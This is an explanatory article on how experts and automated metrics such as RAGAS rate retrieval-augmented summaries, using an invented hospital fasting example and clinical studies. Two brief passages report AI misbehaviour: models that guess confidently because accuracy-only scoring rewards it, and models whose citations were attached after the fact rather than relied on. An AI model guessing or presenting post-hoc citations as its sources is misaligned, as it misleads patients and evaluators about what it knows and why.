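# Expert rating of retrieval-augmented summaries, and how it compares with automated metrics

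## What is rated in a retrieval-augmented summary

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes a reply from them. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) traces the method to work at Meta AI in 2020. Developers adopted it because a language model's training data ends at some date, and because models produce false statements when they lack relevant information.

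The two common ways to evaluate a retrieval-augmented summary are to have experts read and rate it, or to have a program score it, usually with the help of another language model. Both require someone to decide first what "good" means. For these summaries it means at least four things, and a summary often does well on some of them and poorly on others.

### From question to summary

*Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. During indexing, before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into short segments and an encoder model turns each segment into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. When someone asks a question, the system turns it into a vector too and retrieves the segments whose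 vectors are nearest. These segments are called the context. The language model receives the question and the context and writes the summary, which many studies call the answer.

The search ranks passages by similarity to the question, and the model writes the summary from the passages it receives. No step in this basic process checks whether a passage is true.

In an invented example, a patient due for a scan asks a hospital's system how long to fast beforehand and whether they can drink water. The system retrieves five passages. The first-ranked passage, from the imaging department's manual, tells patients to fast for six hours. The third, from a leaflet, says they may drink water until two hours before the scan. The other three don't answer the question, though the second mentions that the scan takes forty minutes. From these passages, the model writes four statements: fast for six hours;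 you may drink water until two hours before; the scan takes forty minutes; bring any earlier images with you.

The manual is out of date. The department has since shortened the fast to four hours, and the search did not find the current edition. The model added the advice about earlier images, which is sound but appears in none of the five passages.

| Statement in the summary | Do the passages support it? | Is it true? | Does it address the question? |
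|---|---|---|---|
| Fast for six hours | Yes | No, the rule is four hours | Yes |
| Water until two hours before | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The scan takes forty minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bring any earlier images | No | Yes | No |

### Four qualities, and why none implies another

Accuracy is whether the summary is correct by the best available knowledge. Experts usually mark it yes or no. The fasting summary fails, even though three of its four statements are true, because the false one is about what the patient wanted to know.

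Faithfulness is the share of the summary's statements that the context supports, whether or not they are true. Here the context supports three of the four statements, including the wrong fasting time, so faithfulness is 0.75. The unsupported statement is the harmless advice about earlier images.

Answer relevance is how directly and completely the summary addresses the question, regardless of whether it is true. The summary does well because it addresses both halves of the question, though it includes two sentences that don't help answer it. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the RAGAS scoring toolkit, also excludes factuality from answer relevance and penalises incomplete or padded replies.

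Context relevance is how much the retrieved passages bear on the question. Two of the five passages here do. The original RAGAS definition is narrower and requires the context to contain only what the question needs, because long contexts cost money and models tend to overlook material in the middle of them. Raters will grade the same search quite differently depending on whether they look for useful material among the five passages or for clutter.

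The evidence suggests that these are four different qualities, so a good score on one does not imply good scores on the rest.

A summary can be faithful to the retrieved passages and still be false. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. If the retrieved passage repeats the popular belief that it does, a model that answers "yes" has followed its context and got the fact wrong. In a test designed as a worst case, the researchers planted such misconceptions in the context, and an ordinary RAG set-up answered correctly only 15.0% of the time. That figure doesn't represent everyday retrieval. A broader test used 2,250 questions whose passages a language model had corrupted, for instance by swapping one name for another. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of these correctly, and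 73.5% when the prompt told it to override passages that contradicted established facts. A model can know from its training that cracking knuckles is safe, but not how long a particular hospital wants people to fast, so that instruction would do little for a patient who asks about fasting.

A correct summary can also lack support in the retrieved passages. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages held enough information to answer them. When the passages did not, leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35–62% of cases, so something in those answers had to come from outside the context. Memory probably explains some of these correct answers but not all, because models still got many right after the researchers removed the questions that they could answer without retrieval.

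In the same study, models gave wrong answers to a fair number of questions even when the passages were sufficient. Joren and colleagues define passages as sufficient if they allow a plausible answer, even an incorrect one, so the fasting passages would qualify.

Answer relevance is the easiest of the four to separate from the others. "Fast for a week and drink nothing" answers the patient's question directly and completely, though it is unsafe advice. "The scan takes forty minutes" is true and faithful to the source but doesn't answer the question.

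### How an outdated passage gets through

The outdated manual is a realistic example because similarity search is poorly suited to avoiding this error. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions are almost equally similar to any question about the policy, so the search does not favor the newer one.

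Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how often a search retrieves outdated documents. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, wrote questions about facts that had changed, and built a search engine that held both the current and older versions of each article. Without weighting by date, outdated documents appeared in the top five results for 88% of questions and current ones for 87%. Weighting by date cut the outdated share to about 50%, but it also cut the current share to 70%. A stricter filter can lose even more of the needed information. In *NuggetIndex* (2026), filtering by time raised the share of retrieved facts that were still valid from 84% to 92%, but recall, the share of needed facts that the search found, fell from 0.497 to 0.002.

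Ouyang and colleagues then tested how models handle outdated passages. Every document showed its date, and the models were instructed to prefer the newest information. Llama 3.1 70B gave incorrect or misleading answers about 4% of the time when it had one correct passage and two irrelevant ones, and 10% of the time when it had one correct passage and one outdated one. For the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate rose from 4% to 22%. The models did worse when the search had found only outdated passages than when it had found nothing relevant, because with nothing relevant they tended to answer that they did not know.

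These results come from 2024 models giving short factual answers, and newer models may well handle dates better. But the last result matches the patient's situation, and a better model would not obviously fix it, because a model cannot use the current manual if the search did not retrieve it.

### What an expert can see

A scoring tool without a reference answer (an answer that experts have written or approved) can compare only the question, the context and the summary. In the fasting case, none of these texts contradicts six hours or mentions the correct figure of four, so the tool cannot detect the error by comparing them. A radiographer from the department marks the summary wrong because they remember that the rule has changed. Es and colleagues, who built their toolkit for settings where reference answers may be missing, acknowledge this limit by describing what it estimates as "proxies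 for correctness". A reference answer would let the tool catch the error, but an expert would first have to write or approve one.

An expert uses judgement as well as current facts to rate an answer. In *Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care*, a physician trained in obstetrics and gynaecology marked ten answers correct or not correct, alongside RAGAS scores for the same system. The physician weighed the literal wording of the Colombian guideline, the context the model had received, and clinical judgement, which can overrule the other two.

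In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a language model's recommendations on breathing support in 20 cases. The recommendations were consistent with published guidelines 95% of the time, but the physicians agreed with them in only 65% of cases. They found incorrect content in three explanations and clinically important information missing in six cases. A check that goes through a summary statement by statement would miss such omissions, because it examines only what was written. Twenty cases is very few, however, and consistency with a guideline is not quite the same as faithfulness to retrieved passages.

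An expert who sees only the summary cannot judge whether it is faithful to the retrieved passages, and may wrongly assume that a claim came from them. Even with the passages, the expert cannot tell from the text whether the model relied on the document it cites or answered from memory and then found a document that agreed. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "citation faithfulness" for cases where the model really relied on the cited document. In the paper's experiments, up to 57% of citations were instead added after the fact. RAGAS uses "faithfulness" to mean that the passages support the summary, which can be true whether or not the model relied on them.

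In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a review of 157 health-care studies, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that researchers use "grounding", "faithfulness" and "hallucination" for overlapping things. The reviewers therefore classified each study by the procedure it described rather than by its label. It is sensible for readers of this literature to do the same.

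### How studies usually do the rating, and what they leave out

Most studies in Brown and colleagues' review of 128 highly cited papers use three to five human raters. The raters give yes/no marks, particularly for whether a passage is relevant or a statement is supported, or they rate relevance, fluency and factuality on three- to five-point scales. In some studies, raters compare two systems' outputs side by side and record a win, tie or loss. Others collect wrong answers and sort them by cause, such as retrieval or reasoning failures.

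*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a recent study with a fairly typical design, put fifty questions about a German guideline on oral cancer to six models, three times each. Three experts, who did not know which model had written each response, rated the 900 responses on 5-point scales for accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity. The maternal-care physician could only rate answers right or wrong, so the two studies' accuracy figures are not comparable. Amugongo and colleagues reviewed 70 health-care studies and found no standardised framework for evaluation.

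The more serious problem is that many papers do not report how closely their raters agreed. Of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues examined, 94 used human evaluation, and only 26 of those reported agreement between raters. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether a gap between two systems reflects the systems or the raters. High agreement cannot be assumed, since Brown and colleagues note that it often falls below 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly. They ask authors to publish their scales, raters' qualifications and agreement statistics.

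Studies assess retrieval less often than the finished text. Only 47 of the 157 studies assessed the retrieved passages separately, and 116 never checked whether the evidence supported the output. Without these checks, raters would mark the fasting summary as wrong, but the team would not learn that the model had reported its source correctly and that the fault lay in the document collection. The team might then try to improve the wrong component. Only nine studies tested what happens when sources conflict.

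Both reviews lean towards short answers and favourable conditions. Of the 157 health-care studies, 89 covered clinical question answering and 24 covered summary or report writing. All but 17 ran entirely offline, outside any clinical workflow. Brown and colleagues selected papers by citation count, which may make practice look tidier than it is.

Expert rating is slow and expensive, and a team that adjusts its search settings or its prompt would need experts to rate the summaries again after every change. Automated metrics are meant to score each new version within the same working day, which is why Es and colleagues offered RAGAS as a way to get "faster evaluation cycles".

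## Marking accuracy as correct or incorrect

A radiographer who marks the fasting summary "incorrect" has applied several rules, which may be unwritten. Another expert with the same knowledge might give more weight to the summary's three true statements and mark it "correct". If raters each follow their own rules, the accuracy figure reflects those rules as well as the quality of the summaries. A study team therefore needs to agree on the rules before marking starts and publish them with the result.

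### The whole summary or each statement

A rater can give the whole summary one mark or mark each statement separately. The fasting summary is incorrect if it gets a single mark, but marking each statement gives it three out of four and records which one was false.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared rating whole answers with rating each sentence, using 300 answers to real patients' questions. Physicians had written a third of the answers, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B the rest. Most answers had fewer than eight sentences. Three physicians rated each answer both ways. Their chance-corrected agreement on correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.88 to 0.90 for sentences. Rating by sentence took about 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer.

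Judging whole answers or single sentences also changed which answers scored higher. The doctors' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 sentence by sentence, while the models' answers scored between 0.92 and 0.98 either way. The doctors wrote less, and the researchers suspect that raters mistook length for quality. That is a guess, but the gap is large enough to be a concern when comparing a system that writes short answers with one that writes long ones.

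A study that marks individual sentences must still combine those marks into one verdict per summary if it reports a yes/no figure. Bologna and colleagues counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence in it was incorrect. This rule is stricter for longer summaries. If each statement had an independent 2% chance of being false, 92% of four-statement summaries would be marked correct, but only 67% of twenty-statement ones. A study of long summaries should therefore also report the share of statements that are false.

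To save time, raters can check a sample of the sentences. In the same study, scores from three sentences per answer correlated above 0.8 with scores from six, for about half the work. Sampling is good enough for comparing systems on average, but a poor way to decide whether a particular summary is safe to use. A rater who checks three of the fasting summary's four statements at random has a one in four chance of missing the wrong fasting time. If one sentence in eight is false, a rater who checks three will miss it more often than not.

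### Which errors and omissions fail a summary

If the fasting summary had given the right fasting time but said the scan took fifty minutes instead of forty, it would fail under the any-error rule. Most radiographers would probably pass it, because the patient would do nothing differently. A more practical rule is to fail a summary only if an error could change what the reader does. The summary with the six-hour fast fails under this rule because the patient would go hungry for two hours longer than necessary. It might pass under a rule that counted only dangerous errors, although a long fast can matter a good deal to someone with diabetes.

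In *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) put 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines to Prof. Valmed, a chatbot certified in Europe as a medical device. They labelled each answer "correct", "inaccurate", "wrong" or "refused". A "correct" answer gave an accurate recommendation, even if its reasoning had small slips. An "inaccurate" answer was partly incomplete or had minor errors that could mislead. A "wrong" answer missed the question or contained incorrect, very incomplete or potentially dangerous information.

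With these definitions, the two main raters agreed almost perfectly, and a third settled the few disagreements. They marked 76.2% of the answers as correct, 14.6% as inaccurate, 6.9% as wrong and 2.3% as refusals. A yes/no study would have had to count the "inaccurate" answers as either correct or wrong, giving the same chatbot an accuracy of either 91% or 76%.

Omissions are harder to mark. A summary that gave the correct four-hour fast but never mentioned water would contain nothing false, yet leave half of the patient's question unanswered. One solution is to mark it correct and record the gap in a separate completeness rating, so that the yes/no mark covers only truth. But some omissions are as dangerous as a false statement. If patients on insulin must ring the department before fasting, a summary for such a patient that omits this instruction should not be marked correct.

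Raters do not reliably agree on what is missing. When Bologna and colleagues asked physicians whether answers communicated the relevant risks, agreement was only 0.24 for whole answers and 0.27 to 0.43 for individual sentences. The researchers attribute this to the task, because a rater has to work out what the answer should have contained. They suggest trying risk checklists. For the fasting question, the checklist would include the fasting time, the rule on water, and the warning about insulin if it applies. Experts would write it before they saw any summaries, and a summary missing any of those points would fail.

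### Replies that decline to answer

If the system had replied that it could not find a current fasting time and that the patient should ring the department, it would have stated nothing false. Most yes/no schemes would still mark this abstention incorrect, just as they would mark the wrong fasting time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that marking answers only as correct or incorrect rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores zero, the same as an abstention. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answered nearly everything, though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors.

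The remedy, long used in school examinations, is to take points off for wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is better than abstaining only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, the system should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it. Their subject was benchmarks for language models, but a team that tunes its prompts to raise an expert-marked accuracy score creates the same incentive to guess.

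Leaving abstentions out of the calculation, by contrast, can make a system look better than it is. Kirschner and colleagues excluded the three questions that Prof. Valmed refused, all about diagnosing brain death, when they compared it with other systems. This makes little difference here, as it would raise the share of correct answers from 76% to 78%, but a system that refused every difficult question would look excellent. It is safer to report correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately.

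For some questions, an ordinary answer is incorrect even if it is accurate. A patient who writes that their throat is swelling after an injection of contrast dye needs to be told to get emergency help, not how to fast before a scan. Someone who asks a hospital's system for stock tips should get a polite refusal. A study that includes such questions needs a separate definition of "correct" for each kind.

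### The Mayo Clinic study

Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) wrote out rules of this sort for a study at the Mayo Clinic, *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*. Of the study's 250 questions, 200 were routine ones about recovery from surgery, spread evenly over 20 topics such as pain, diet and wound care. Another 20 described emergencies, and 30 had nothing to do with surgery.

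Three systems answered all 250 questions, using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same written guidance. The text system retrieved passages by similarity, the usual method. The graph system used a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that software had extracted from the guidance, such as a link between a symptom and the action it calls for. The combined system used both, and for 112 questions it gave the text system's answer word for word. Answers averaged 63 words for the graph system and about 130 for the other two.

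Three clinicians then marked all 750 answers in random order, without knowing which system had produced them.

| Type of question | The answer is correct if it |
|---|---|
| Routine | gives clinically appropriate guidance based on the documents |
| Emergency | recognises the urgency and sends the patient to urgent care |
| Unrelated to surgery | declines, or explains what the system is for |
| Dependent on private details, such as an appointment time | says that it lacks access to them and refers the patient to the surgical team |

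An answer counted as correct if at least two of the three clinicians marked it correct. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* used the same rule on 150 questions, and likewise scored refusals of unrelated questions separately from clinical answers.

The clinicians also rated completeness from 1 (the answer missed almost everything needed to respond safely) to 5 (it fully covered the reference answer). They scored relevance from 0 to 3, giving an answer one point each for being sensible, specific to the question and useful in context.

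| | Combined | Text | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 250 questions | 96.8% (93.8–98.4) | 94.8% (91.3–96.9) | 56.0% (49.8–62.0) |
| Accuracy, 20 emergencies | 75.0% (53.1–88.8) | 75.0% (53.1–88.8) | 65.0% (43.3–81.9) |
| Accuracy, 30 unrelated questions | 93.3% (78.7–98.2) | 83.3% (66.4–92.7) | 93.3% (78.7–98.2) |
| Accuracy if all three clinicians must agree | 95.6% | 92.4% | 41.6% |
| Mean completeness (1–5) | 4.73 | 4.64 | 2.70 |
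| Mean relevance (0–3) | 2.91 | 2.88 | 1.84 |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, the range of true accuracies that fit the observed counts reasonably well.

Despite its headline figure of 96.8%, the combined system did poorly on emergencies, which matter most for safety. It got six of the 220 clinical questions wrong, and five of those were among the 20 emergency questions. It did not send a patient with a hot, swollen, painful leg (a possible sign of a blood clot) to emergency care, nor one who had suddenly lost feeling in an arm. The text system also missed both. With so few emergency questions, the combined system's true accuracy on them is very uncertain, but even the top of the interval, 88.8%, would be poor. Prabha and colleagues conclude that a clinician should review every answer before a patient sees it.

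The combined system's two-point lead over the text system is weak evidence that it is better. Both systems answered the same questions, so only the five on which they differed can distinguish them. The combined system got all five right. If the systems were equally good, all five would favor the same one about 6% of the time, just as five coin tosses would all land the same way. Correcting for comparing three pairs of systems raises this to 19%.

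The clinicians' overall agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version for three or more raters) of 0.854. Even so, the graph system scored 14 points lower when all three clinicians had to agree, presumably because its brief answers were more often borderline. In the fasting case, a majority vote would pass the summary if two of the three radiographers had missed the rule change. Under a unanimous rule, the one who knew about the change could fail the summary, but so could one who was mistaken. Where a wrong answer could hurt someone, it makes sense to recheck any answer with a split vote.

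The team took its reference answers from the same documents that the systems searched, which weakens the study. In the fasting example, a reference answer taken from the outdated imaging manual would also be six hours, and the summary would match it. The team preferred the most recent guidance where documents disagreed, but that works only if the newer version is among them. Otherwise a rater has to overrule the reference answer from personal knowledge, and the marking rules should state whether raters may do so.

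Prabha and colleagues also ran RAGAS on all three systems. On context recall, the share of the reference answer that the retrieved passages support, the combined system scored 0.851, the text system 0.796 and the graph system 0.703. This order matches the clinicians' ranking, as does the order by similarity to the reference answer. The text system came first on context precision, which reflects whether useful passages rank near the top, with 0.778 against 0.730 for the combined system. RAGAS scores for faithfulness and answer correctness, which would have been closest to the clinicians' judgement of the text, are missing because the computation failed.

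The researchers separately had Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had written the answers, grade them from 1 to 5 against the reference answers. They then converted the grades to yes/no, and 89.2%, 88.4% and 40.0% of the answers counted as factually correct. These figures are again in the same order as the clinicians', but each is 6 to 16 points lower.

The team compared only these rankings, not the marks for individual answers. They argued that the scores could not be correlated case by case because the clinicians and the model had used different scales. This isn't convincing, because a rank correlation does not need matching scales, and once the model's grades were yes/no marks, the team could have counted how often they matched the clinicians'. Ranking three systems correctly is easy when one is far behind, and a hospital could not tell from the ranking whether the automated score would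 have caught the answer about the swollen leg.

### The interval around an accuracy figure

The Mayo Clinic study uses Wilson intervals, which suit yes/no marks on small samples. The textbook method instead extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed accuracy *p*, where the standard error for *n* summaries is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 90 correct out of 100, that gives 84% to 96%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this method is erratic when accuracy is very high or very low and the sample is small. If a system gets 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

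The Wilson method starts from the possible true accuracies instead. For each candidate value θ, it works out the standard error that θ itself would produce, √(θ(1 − θ)/*n*), and keeps θ if the observed accuracy lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two limits gives, with *z* = 1.96:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

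For 90 correct out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 83% to 94%, with its centre at 88.5%. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The centre is below the observed 90% in the first case because the formula pulls it towards one half. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that this pull helps to stop the interval from having zero width or extending above 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which performed best in its tests on simulated yes/no data, along with a Bayesian alternative, the Jeffreys interval.

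Results from small studies look much less decisive with a confidence interval. In *Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care*, the accuracy index is the sum of the physician's ten yes/no marks divided by ten. Even a score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 60% to 98%.

The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen. It doesn't account for errors in the marks or for differences between these questions and what people will really ask. The Mayo Clinic team wrote its own questions and used 50 of the 250 to tune the systems before testing them on the full set, so the real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

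### Grading accuracy instead

With a yes/no mark, a slightly wrong summary and a dangerous one get the same score. Grading accuracy from 1 to 5 records the difference, but people then tend to average the grades, which can hide the failures.

*Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with longer texts. The system summarizes a heart patient's hospital stay from their record, and retrieves summaries of similar earlier patients to use as examples. The doctors' own versions averaged 310 words. Fifteen cardiac surgeons each graded the same ten AI summaries, with the doctor's note for each patient alongside. Mean correctness was 3.56, above the 3 that the team had set in advance as acceptable for a draft, but 35 of the 150 ratings were a 1 or a 2.

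Most of those low ratings were unfair. In 26 of the 35, the apparent error was in the postoperative day, the count of days since the operation. The researchers checked the dates against the patients' records and found such errors in none of the ten AI summaries but in four of the ten doctors' notes. The surgeons had evidently marked summaries down for disagreeing with faulty notes used as the reference. The remaining low ratings concerned a few inaccuracies and simplifications, such as shortening "IV amio and lopressor" to "amiodarone", which leaves out lopressor.

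Yes/no marks would not have prevented this, because the surgeons would have failed the same summaries for the same reason. The team could trace the problem because it knew what the surgeons had objected to and could consult the records. Raters should therefore give a short reason whenever they fail a summary, and someone should check that reason against the original source before the mark counts.

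It is also possible to collect grades and convert them to a decision afterwards. An early example is vRAG-Eval, which Wang, Garcia Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Quality of Answers for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed at the payments company Visa. It gives each answer a grade against a reference answer:

| Grade | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off-topic, or at odds with the reference; includes fabrication | Reject |
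| 2 | Honestly admits that it cannot answer | Reject |
| 3 | Relevant, with notable inaccuracies | Reject |
| 4 | Acceptable but not exhaustive | Accept |
| 5 | Fully accurate and comprehensive | Accept |

The summary with the wrong fasting time would probably get a 3, and the reply telling the patient to ring the department would get a 2. That order seems the wrong way round for a hospital. The conversion then rejects both, so anyone who sees only the decisions cannot tell the honest reply from the false summary.

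Staff experts and GPT-4 graded a test system's answers to 155 questions from Visa employees. They gave the same grade in only 29.7% of cases, but in 82.6% they agreed on whether to accept the answer. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4 rejected 77% of the answers and the experts 72%, and two graders rejecting at random at those rates would agree about 62% of the time. Both GPT-4 and the test system are long out of date, but chance agreement is worth calculating for any yes/no comparison in which most answers fall on one side.

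## Rating answer relevance and context relevance on ordered scales

Visa's five grades combine several judgements in one number, so a higher average grade after a change to the system doesn't show whether the answers have become more accurate or more complete.

Ordered scales suit qualities that come in degrees, such as how much of a question a summary addresses. They work only if each scale covers one quality and raters know what each point means.

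### One quality per scale

Suppose a hospital rates summaries from 1 to 5, where 5 means "correct, complete and concise", 3 means "partly correct, incomplete or too long", and 1 means "wrong or irrelevant". One rater gives the fasting summary a 1 because it is wrong on the main point. Another gives it a 3 because most of it is right. A different summary, which gives the correct four hours but never mentions water, also gets a 3. The hospital needs a newer manual to fix the first summary and probably a better prompt or search to fix the second, but it can't tell the two problems apart from a score of 3.

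Adding up points has a similar drawback, since an answer can score 2 out of 3 on the Mayo Clinic's relevance index by missing any one of its three criteria.

If accuracy has its own yes/no mark, raters still have to judge how much of the question the summary answers and how much of the summary the reader needs. Abeysinghe and Circi drew this distinction in *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications* in 2024, when they evaluated EdTalk, a chatbot that answers questions about education reports. Their "relevance" item measured whether the question required the facts in the answer, and "informativeness" measured whether the answer gave all the facts the question required.

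For the fasting question, the two scales could look like this:

| Scale and score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage 1 | Answers no part of the question | "The scan takes forty minutes." |
| Coverage 2 | Touches on the subject but answers no part | "You will need to prepare before the scan." |
| Coverage 3 | Answers at least one part and leaves another out | "Fast for six hours." |
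| Coverage 4 | Answers every part, at least one of them vaguely | "Fast for six hours. You may drink a little beforehand." |
| Coverage 5 | Answers every part clearly enough to act on | "Fast for six hours. You may drink water until two hours before." |
| Focus 1 | Unneeded material hides the answer | The same two sentences in the middle of a page about the imaging department |
| Focus 2 | Has unneeded material, but the answer is easy to find | The original summary, with its scan length and earlier images |
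| Focus 3 | Everything helps to answer the question | The two sentences on their own |

The original summary scores 5 for coverage and 2 for focus, and it fails on accuracy. Each result points to a different repair.

### Describing the points

A scale should have as many points as its designers can describe differently. The focus scale has three points here because it is hard to describe five degrees of padding that raters would recognise. Abeysinghe and Circi cite advice from van der Lee and colleagues, who in a 2019 paper on evaluating generated text recommended 5- or 7-point scales and at least 100 questions. Abeysinghe and Circi also warn that ratings shift with positive or negative wording. "How much of the question does the summary answer?" is therefore safer than "Do you agree that the summary is relevant?"

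In the EdTalk study, the two raters received examples of answers that deserved a 1, a 3 and a 5, and decided for themselves what 2 and 4 meant. Their agreement on relevance was only 0.31 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. The undefined points may have lowered agreement, but so may a difference in knowledge, since one rater was an expert on the reports and the other a novice.

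In *Human-Centered Evaluation of RAG Outputs*, Mangold and Hoffmann (2025) describe a questionnaire for retrieval-augmented replies and the problems with their drafts of it. They began with a published list of qualities that make generated answers useful and turned each into an item with a 5-point scale, labelled at 1, 3 and 5. They then tried the items on 38 replies to researchers' questions about papers. In some items, the labels mentioned different things at different points on the scale, which confused the raters. Two items, "logical coherence" and "internal consistency", were too similar to tell apart. No item covered repetition, although some replies made the same point several times.

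The final questionnaire has 12 items, on qualities such as completeness, depth, consistency with the source, fit with what the user wanted, clarity and repetition. A few of its scales still have faults. On the depth item, a reply gets a 1 if it is "too deep or too shallow", so developers can't tell from a low score whether to lengthen or shorten it. On the item for consistency with the source, a faithful paraphrase fits both the label for 5, which includes an "absolutely correct summary", and the label for 3, "meaning remains the same".

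Mangold and Hoffmann tested the questionnaire with two raters and four replies, and one of the raters could see GPT-4o's ratings. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.91. The degrees of freedom they report (11 and 11) fit a comparison across the twelve items, not the four replies. If so, the correlation shows that the raters agreed on which qualities were strong, but gives little evidence of whether they agreed on which replies were better. Mangold and Hoffmann say that two raters are too few to validate a questionnaire, so this one is best used as a list of candidate items.

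They also dropped an item on factual correctness because they thought consistency with the source was enough for a system that answers from documents. A rater using their questionnaire would have nowhere to record that six hours is wrong. They advise choosing accurate source documents, but the hospital believed its documents were accurate.

### Keeping relevance apart from truth

An early version of the questionnaire had an item called "topical correctness", which was meant to measure whether the reply fitted what the user wanted to know. GPT-4o rated it on that basis, but the human rater gave lower scores when the facts were wrong. Mangold and Hoffmann blamed the name and changed it to "user intent correctness". The change may not fix the problem, since the new name also contains "correctness".

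A better approach is to word the question so that it separates coverage from accuracy: "If every statement in this summary were true, how much of the question would it answer?" Raters can practise on extreme cases before they start. "Fast for a week and drink nothing" should get a 5 for coverage, and a rater who gives it a 1 has misunderstood the scale. The opposite case is a true reply to a different question. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which the question is about the facts of some crimes and the reply correctly describes the sentences imposed. To check whether accuracy is affecting coverage ratings during the study, the team can include two copies of one summary that differ only in the fasting time, such as four hours and six. Both copies should get the same coverage rating.

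A checklist written in advance helps with partial answers as much as it does with omissions. For the fasting question, it lists the length of the fast and the rule on water.

Raters also need a rule for identifying padding, because some unrequested information is valuable. A patient who takes insulin may not ask whether the fast is safe for them, but needs the warning. Raters can count a statement as needed if the reader needs it to act safely on the answer, which would exclude the scan's length.

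Like yes/no marks, these scales don't suit abstentions, so the rater should tick a separate box and leave the scales blank. If the system writes that it can't find a current fasting time but that water is allowed until two hours beforehand, the rater ticks the box but still gives a 3 for coverage, because the reply answers one of the question's two parts.

Someone must then decide whether the abstention was justified. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), the system should answer if the context supports an answer, even among distracting passages, and abstain if the answer is missing or the context is misleading. By this rule, the system should have declined to give a fasting time because the only passage about it was out of date, but nothing in the context showed that it was. Raters should therefore record separately whether the context contained an answer and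 whether that answer was right, so that a system is not marked down for relying on the hospital's own manual.

### What to ask about the passages

Raters can grade each retrieved passage or the context as a whole. In the fasting example, two of the five passages are useful, and it takes both to answer the whole question. Grades for single passages would show that the search returned three useless passages and ranked one of them second, but not whether the other two were enough. Five copies of the same manual page would each get a high grade, even though four of them add nothing.

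Raters also need to know whether they are grading a passage's topic or its usefulness. A passage about the length of the scan is on topic but useless for this question. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has handled this distinction in several ways. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), assessors graded documents as if they were gathering material for a report, and "very valuable" meant that the information would appear in the report's lead paragraph. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), assessors could label a document "topical", but it earned 0 points, the same as an irrelevant document.

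A stricter test is whether the context contains enough information to answer the question. Joren and colleagues apply this test to the whole context and ask for a yes or no. Under their definition, context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong, but not if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Suppose the search had found both the old and new manual pages, one giving six hours and the other four. Without dates, the context would be insufficient because a reader could not tell which rule applied. Dates on both pages would make it sufficient. Raters may combine facts from several passages but may not supply a missing link. For example, a passage that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born.

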